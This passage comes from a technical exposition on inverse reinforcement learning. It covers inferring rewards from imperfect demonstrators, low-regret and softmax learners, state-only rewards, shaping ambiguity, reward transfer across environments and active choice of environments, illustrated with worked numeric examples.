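Under the wrong reward, policy k then trails the best policy by more than εₖ − δ, and the best policy falls short by more than δ, so policy k falls short by more than its limit, εₖ. If the observer can exclude every such reward in this way, the mismatch is at most δ. Kim and colleagues prove that a finite number of policies can be enough, but the policies' limits have to be nearly exact.

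If every limit is above zero, some mismatch always remains, because rewards that are almost constant satisfy all the limits and some of them slightly favour the wrong actions. In the two-state world, an observer who had the two limits from the table but did not know the final policy could not rule out u = w = −0.5, a reward under which always staying would be best.

Even without any mismatch, the theorems would guarantee only what an optimal policy reveals about the reward. The two-state table shows that limits on earlier policies can narrow the set of possible rewards further, but neither theorem bounds by how much.

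### Tests with imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. In one test, demonstrator k knew how to use the first k portals, much like a learner who discovers them one at a time. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. They compared their method with a maximum-entropy estimator, which treats every demonstrator as a soft learner that has converged. The scores, averaged over 20 maps, measure how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

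| Demonstrators | Method | Score with 1 demonstrator | Score with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Limits on shortfall | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Limits on shortfall | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Each demonstrator had one portal and none was close to optimal, but together they covered all the portals. The maximum-entropy estimator hardly improved because it kept fitting the mistakes that most demonstrators shared.

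These scores do not measure how close the inferred reward is to the true one. A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing, from the remaining set, the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. Like Ng and Russell's criterion for optimal policies, this choice adds a preference that the behaviour does not contain.

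They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and made errors with the others. The model scored a fully correct answer higher than one with at most one error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

In practice, the observer may not know the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking whether the inferred reward still performs well. A known guarantee on the learner's regret can also supply a limit.

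### What low regret reveals

If a bandit learner's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), its average behaviour falls short of the best option by at most f(T)/T. Kim and colleagues use this kind of bound. For a no-regret learner the bound shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving the observer with the inequalities for an optimal policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that low regret alone guarantees nothing more. In their setting, the observer predicts the reward in every round, and its errors are summed. To predict the best action, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to the learner's previous action and 0 to all others. An agent that optimised this prediction would copy the learner one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss would be at most 1 + f(T), so its average loss would also shrink to zero. For several states, they have the agent copy the learner's last action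 in each state, and they give a bound of f(T) plus the number of states.

No similar guarantee is possible for the rewards themselves. Suppose a learner always picks the first of two options. It has no regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both 0.5.

The observer sees the same record in both cases, so in at least one of them the prediction must be wrong by an average of at least 0.25 per round for some option, however long the observer watches. This learner never explores, but the earlier example of a learner that explores on a fixed schedule and then commits shows that exploration would not necessarily help. Guo and colleagues can recover the gaps because their observer knows how the learner decides to give up an option.

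Low regret reveals more when payoffs vary between rounds in ways the observer can see. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer how much a click is worth to companies that bid repeatedly for advertising space. They assume that the bidders have low regret but not that they use any particular learning algorithm. In the notation of Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, each alternative bid z gives one inequality:

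v · Δx(z) − Δp(z) ≥ −r.

Here v is the value of a click and r is the bidder's regret per round. Δx(z) is how many more clicks per round the actual bids won than z would have, and Δp(z) is how much more they cost.

For example, suppose a click costs 1 in half the rounds and 3 in the other half, and an advertiser always bids 2, so it buys only the clicks that cost 1. It could have bid 0 and bought none, or bid 4 and bought all of them. If its regret is at most r, the value it places on a click must be between 1 − 2r and 3 + 2r. More variation in price could narrow this range. Because the payments are in money, the observer also learns the scale of that value. By contrast, a learner with a fixed reward faces the same payoffs in every round, and the observer knows none of them.

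The observer usually does not know the regret either, so Nekipelov and colleagues compute every pair of value and regret that fits the bids. Hartline describes choosing the value with the smallest possible regret as a reasonable way to get a single answer. In data from Microsoft's advertising auctions, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their inferred value. Advertisers had almost no regret on some listings, but on most they had enough to suggest that they were still learning.

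### A learner that settles on a softmax policy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner that never stops taking inferior actions. In round t it follows the softmax rule, choosing action a with probability proportional to exp(R̂ₜ(a)/α), where R̂ₜ is its current estimate of the rewards and α is a fixed temperature. The observer does not know how the learner updates its estimates, but assumes that they approach the true rewards in the sense that the largest error in each round, summed over T rounds, is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T.

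A learner of this kind has low regret only if all the options are equally good. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, it would settle into choosing the worse one 27% of the time. The observer can use this rate to measure how much worse that option is.

The estimator counts how often the learner has chosen each action so far. It then treats the frequencies p̂(a) as if they came from a converged policy:

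R(a) = α ln p̂(a) + constant.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the constant by assuming that the observer knows the sum of the rewards. Once the learner has tried every action, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in round t is at most

(2α/κ) · √(2 ln(2K(T−1)/δ)/(t−1)) + (1/κ) · f(t−1)/(t−1).

Here K is the number of actions, and κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the observed frequencies or in the final policy. The first term bounds the sampling error and the second bounds the learner's own errors. If f(t) = √t, both terms shrink roughly as 1/√t. For problems with several states, a similar bound applies to the Q-values in each state, with less weight on states the learner rarely visits.

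For the two options worth 1 and 0, with α = 1 and 95% confidence, the terms are about 0.39 and 0.04 after 10,000 rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, the learner would eventually choose the worse option once in 22,000 rounds. The bound would then guarantee an error below 0.1 only after more than 100 billion rounds.

The estimator pools all the learner's actions and ignores their order. Suppose the learner believes for 100 rounds that the two options are equal, then knows their true rewards for the next 900. With α = 1, it should choose the better option about 70.8% of the time overall. The observer would then infer a reward gap of 0.89 instead of 1. Dropping the first 100 rounds would remove this bias and raise the standard error only from 0.070 to 0.075.

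For this method, early learning therefore adds error rather than extra information. The bound guarantees that the error fades, leaving the observer with what a converged softmax policy would have revealed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open two conjectures about the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax policies for the predicted and true rewards, summed over all rounds. For a single state, they conjecture that some algorithm can keep this total below a constant times √(KT)/α. For several states, the conjectured bound is √T/α times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. These bounds would avoid two restrictions of their existing bound on the divergence, which applies only after the learner has tried every action and includes a factor of 1/κ that can be very large.

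They add that such an algorithm would also find the best action, with a total loss of the same order as the total divergence. But their proof uses the square root of the divergence, which gives a weaker rate when the options are nearly equal. If the total divergence grew as √T, the total loss could grow as T^(3/4), though the loss per round would still shrink to zero.

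## State-only rewards and learners seen in several environments

Soft and gradient updates leave the observer with a class of rewards that differ by g(s) − γ · E[g(next state)]. This term depends only on the discount and the transition probabilities, which further updates don't change, so observing more updates would not narrow the class. Changing the reference policy would not narrow it either. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a learner is penalised for deviating from any fixed reference policy, the reward changes that preserve the best policy are exactly the shaping terms of this form.

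The observer can remove the ambiguity by knowing that the reward has a property shaping would violate, or by seeing the learner in another environment where the shaping terms are different.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the learner receives R(s) in state s whatever it does there. Once a soft learner has converged, its policy satisfies R(s) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(next state)] for every action. Subtracting the equation for action b from the one for action a gives

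α ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ · (E[v(next state) after a] − E[v(next state) after b]).

The immediate reward cancels when two actions are compared, so the learner can prefer one only because of where it leads. The action probabilities therefore reveal differences in v, which a converged policy otherwise does not constrain.

In one version of the two-state world, the reward in B is 1 whether the learner stays or leaves. With α = 1, the learner heads for B with probability 0.622 from either state, so the log-odds are 0.5. Dividing by the discount gives v(B) − v(A) = 1, and substituting this into the formula gives R(B) − R(A) = 1, which determines the reward up to an added constant.

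The original reward is not state-only, since in B it rewards only staying. A state-only reward would give u = R(B) − R(A) and w = R(A) − R(B), so u would equal −w, but the recovered values are 1 and −2. The log-odds of heading for B would also be the same in both states, but they are 0.35 in A and 1.35 in B. More generally, Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward fits a soft policy if and only if a single function v satisfies the equation above for every state and pair of actions.

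Even when the reward is state-only, the learner's actions may not influence its future enough to reveal that reward. For example, a learner on a chessboard that has to move one square up, down, left or right at every step alternates between black and white squares whatever it does. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square raises the return of all policies from a given start by the same amount, so no behaviour can reveal the bonus. If the learner could stay in place by bumping into the edge, it would have some control over the colour of its next square, and the bonus would affect its choices.

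Cao and colleagues show that the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next state doesn't depend on the action, whatever the current state. In a deterministic environment, this condition holds exactly when every two states are linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the learner can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The chessboard fails the condition because no chain links a black square to a white one.

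Randomness can make it impossible to identify a reward from the learner's behavior, even when all the states are linked. Suppose that in every state the learner can either move to a middle state or toss a fair coin that sends it left or right. Raising the reward on the left by 1 and lowering it on the right by 1 leaves the average value of the coin toss unchanged, so the learner behaves as before. The test of links is enough in a random environment only if each state has as many independent actions as possible next states, and here there are two actions but three next states.

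Jacq and colleagues use the same restriction for a learner that has not converged. Their inversion formula first gives a reward r̄(s,a) from one soft update. They then look for a state-only reward R and a potential f that minimise

Σ (r̄(s,a) − R(s) − f(s) + γ · E[f(next state)])²,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This is an ordinary least-squares problem if R and f are tables. On their grid world, the regression recovered the true reward up to a constant too small to see on the plot's colour scale, and a policy trained on it came within about 10⁻¹⁰ of the best possible score. They cite an earlier result that the method works in deterministic environments, but the chessboard is deterministic and it would fail there.

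A regression also returns an answer when its assumption is false. For the original two-state reward, it would estimate that B's reward is 1.5 higher than A's. Under that estimate, always moving from A would look better than always staying, although the two are worth the same under the true reward. The only sign of the error would be the fit, which misses each of the four entries of r̄ by 0.25. If the policies were estimated from a few hundred actions, the observer could easily mistake a misfit of that size for noise.

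### One reward, two discounts

An observer who cannot restrict the reward can look for a second environment. Suppose the two-state learner, or another with the same reward, also acts with a discount of 0.9. Shaping then leaves a different combination unchanged:

- at 0.5, r(A,go) − 2r(A,stay) + r(B,stay) = 1
- at 0.9, r(A,go) − 10r(A,stay) + 9r(B,stay) = 9

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 8 · (r(B,stay) − r(A,stay)) = 8, so staying in B gives a reward 1 higher than staying in A. This difference can't be determined from either policy alone. Since u = 1, leaving A gives the same reward as staying there, and since w = −2, leaving B gives a reward 1 lower than staying there. The observer now knows all four rewards up to a common constant.

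An observer who sees only the converged soft policy at each discount can do this, because the policy's logarithms give the combinations directly. The table lists them for α = 1.

| State and action | ln π at discount 0.5 | ln π at discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.8824 | −1.0938 |
| A, go | −0.5340 | −0.4079 |
| B, stay | −0.2308 | −0.1700 |
| B, go | −1.5792 | −1.8559 |

The second column gives −0.4079 + 10(1.0938) − 9(0.1700) = 9. It also gives −10 for the counterpart of w, a value the observer can already predict from the other three numbers. If the prediction failed, the two policies could not come from the same reward under the assumed discounts and transitions.

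The general condition, due to Cao and colleagues, covers any pair of environments with the same states and actions. Write γ₁ and E₁ for the discount and expectation in one environment, and γ₂ and E₂ for those in the other. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if

g₁(s) − γ₁ · E₁[g₁(next state)] = g₂(s) − γ₂ · E₂[g₂(next state)] for all s and a

holds only when g₁ or g₂ is constant. In other words, no change to the reward counts as shaping in both environments, except for adding a constant. At most one reward, up to a constant, then fits both soft policies.

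This is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test of a matrix's rank. The matrix has one row for each state–action pair and two columns for each of the n states, one for the weight of g₁ and one for that of g₂. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. For the two-state world at discounts of 0.5 and 0.9, the rank is the required 3. Rolland and colleagues also generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials.

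When the environments differ only in their discount, their test reduces to the condition for state-only rewards. Suppose the same change to the reward is shaping with g₁ at discount γ₁ and with g₂ at discount γ₂. Then g₁(s) − g₂(s) equals the expected next value of γ₁g₁ − γ₂g₂, so that expected value can't depend on the action. If only constant functions have an expected next value that doesn't depend on the action, g₁ and g₂ must both be constant. A second discount therefore wouldn't help on the chessboard.

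The two discounts also need to be far apart. If the second were 0.51 instead of 0.9, the two combinations would be almost the same, and an error of 0.01 in one of them would shift the inferred difference between B and A by 0.25. At 0.9 the same error shifts it by about 0.001, although the combination is harder to estimate because its coefficients are larger. Cao and colleagues tried discounts of 0.95 and 0.25 in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Six runs of their fitting method on one policy reproduced the behaviour closely but did not recover the true reward. When they used both policies, all six runs came close to the true reward, up to a constant.

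### A learner with a deadline

A single agent in a single environment can provide similar evidence if it has to stop at a known time. Cao and colleagues consider a soft agent that acts for a fixed number of steps with the same reward function throughout. Its policy depends on how many steps are left, so the observer sees policies that combine the same reward with different futures.

Two steps are enough in the two-state world if nothing happens after the deadline. On the last step, only the immediate reward counts. The agent leaves A half the time and stays in B 73% of the time, so leaving A gives the same reward as staying, and staying in B gives 1 more than leaving. On the step before, it leaves A 57.7% of the time. The rise from 50% can come only from the value of being in B for the last step. The observer can work out from its size that staying in B gives 1 more than staying in A, so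 the rewards are again known up to a constant.

So a changing policy can remove the shaping ambiguity, but here the policy changes because fewer steps remain, not because the agent is still learning. The result also requires the reward to be the same at every step. If the reward may vary over time, the shaping ambiguity comes back, with a separate potential for each step.

### When a shaped reward misleads

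All rewards in the class rank the policies identically in the original environment, so the differences between them have no practical effect there. They matter when someone uses the inferred reward in an environment with different dynamics.

Suppose the observer of the two-state learner chooses the reward with g(A) = 0 and g(B) = 10. It pays 0 for staying in A, −5 for leaving A, 6 for staying in B and 10 for leaving B. These numbers give u = 1 and w = −2, so the reward fits everything the learner did. Now suppose the environment changes so that an attempt to move between the states succeeds only half the time. Under the true reward, the best policy is still to try to leave A and to stay in B, which is worth 0.67 from A and 2 from B.

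Under the shaped reward, the best policy is now the exact opposite. The −5 for leaving A offset the higher value of being in B, but the learner now receives it for failed attempts too, so it prefers to stay in A. In B, it gets 10 every time it tries to leave, even when it fails. An agent trained on this reward would stay in A, try to leave B, and get nothing under the true reward.

The version with staying set to zero would still have led to the right policy in the new world, but an observer who had seen only the original world could not have known which of the two rewards to trust. An observer who sees the learner in both worlds can rule out the misleading reward. With unreliable moves, shaping leaves r(A,go) − 1.5r(A,stay) + 0.5r(B,stay) unchanged, and this quantity is 0.5 under the true reward but −2 under the misleading one.

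An observer often doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from two environments are safe to use in a third exactly when watching the agent in the third would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. This matters because some rewards can't be fully identified from any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes on its own, even if it changes differently in each environment. A bonus that depends only on that part adds the same amount to every policy's return.

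They tested this on a grid where a changing wind pushes the agent. After the observer had seen agents under four different wind patterns, further environments added nothing. The inferred reward still differed from the true one, but it produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern the observer had not seen. In a model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, but the inferred reward was safe to use with much larger shocks. Once the observer knew the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, it could recover the weights exactly.

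### Environments that differ too little

The rank test assumes that the observer knows the policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where two environments pass the test and the observer can still be badly wrong about the reward. There are two states, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step. In the first environment, the actions don't affect the next state. In the second, only one action does, and its effect has size β. The agents therefore have little reason to prefer any action, and their behaviour is almost optimal even for the opposite reward, which gives −1 per step in the state that gave 1.

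Any β above zero satisfies the rank condition, but if β is small, the two rewards are hard to distinguish from a finite sample. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave the good state, training on the opposite reward loses 4.81, compared with a value of 10 for staying in the good state forever.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a flat subspace in the space of rewards, and all these subspaces share the constant rewards. The relevant angle θ measures how far apart two of them are at their closest, once the constants are set aside. If both observed agents are within ε of optimal under the inferred reward, then in any new environment the loss is at most a constant times

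ε / sin²(θ/2).

For small angles, halving θ quadruples the bound. They also prove that a reward inferred from only one environment works approximately in new environments whose shaping subspace is close to the original one. The constants in both bounds grow exponentially as the temperature falls and can be very large, so the theorems are more useful for choosing which environments to compare than for deciding how much data to collect. In their grid-world tests, where one agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle and the inferred rewards transferred better.

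### Choosing what to watch

An observer who can choose the tasks does not need the agent to act randomly. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who has the same private state-only reward in many tasks, each of which adds its own known reward. For instance, someone parking a car wants to get into the space but also cares about not boxing in the neighbours. The person always acts optimally, so a single demonstration gives only inequalities that the reward must satisfy.

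To measure the private reward, the observer builds a world in which the person can either stay in a state forever or move to a reference state worth 0. In each task, the observer adds a known reward to each state. If the person stays, the private reward plus the added reward is at least 0, and if they leave, the sum is at most 0. Suppose a state's private reward is 0.3, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With no added reward the person stays, so the private reward is at least 0. With −0.5 added they leave, so it is at most 0.5. With −0.25 added they stay, so it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task halves the range for all states at once, so ten tasks narrow its width from 2 to about 0.002. Because the added rewards have known units, the observer also learns the scale of the private reward.

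If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer may never identify the reward, since the same task could come up every time. Amin and colleagues therefore count the mistakes of an agent that acts on the person's behalf. The agent makes a mistake when its policy falls short by more than ε, and only then does it see a demonstration. A repeated task that reveals nothing new adds no mistakes, because the agent already knows how to do it. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards, acts on the one at the centre, and uses each demonstration to cut away half of the ellipsoid. With d unknown rewards, it makes at most on the order of d² ln(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks there are.

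Between these extremes, the observer may have a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this case for a converged soft agent with a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the agent's policy would respond to a change in each combination of weights. After a warm-up that goes through the environments in turn, they pick the environment that would reveal most about the combinations they know least about.

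They prove that the loss in any listed environment then falls in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. After the warm-up, the rate depends on the number of weights the observer can identify, not on the length of the list. In an environment outside the list, a further loss may remain, regardless of the number of demonstrations, if the best policy there depends on combinations that no listed environment reveals.

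One test used 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Choosing mazes by this rule, without the warm-up, worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The rule often picked mazes whose goals were all walled off. The agent wandered at random in these mazes, so the observer could infer that all the squares the agent could reach were worth the same.

In another test, the observer saw 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments that differed to varying degrees. Villin and colleagues then trained agents on the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss averaged 0.13 when the observer chose by the rule without a warm-up, 0.20 when it took the environments in turn, and 0.24 when it watched only one. When all ten environments were about equally different, the rule chose them almost equally often and did little better than taking turns. The version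 without the warm-up did best in these tests, although the proof covers only the version with a warm-up.
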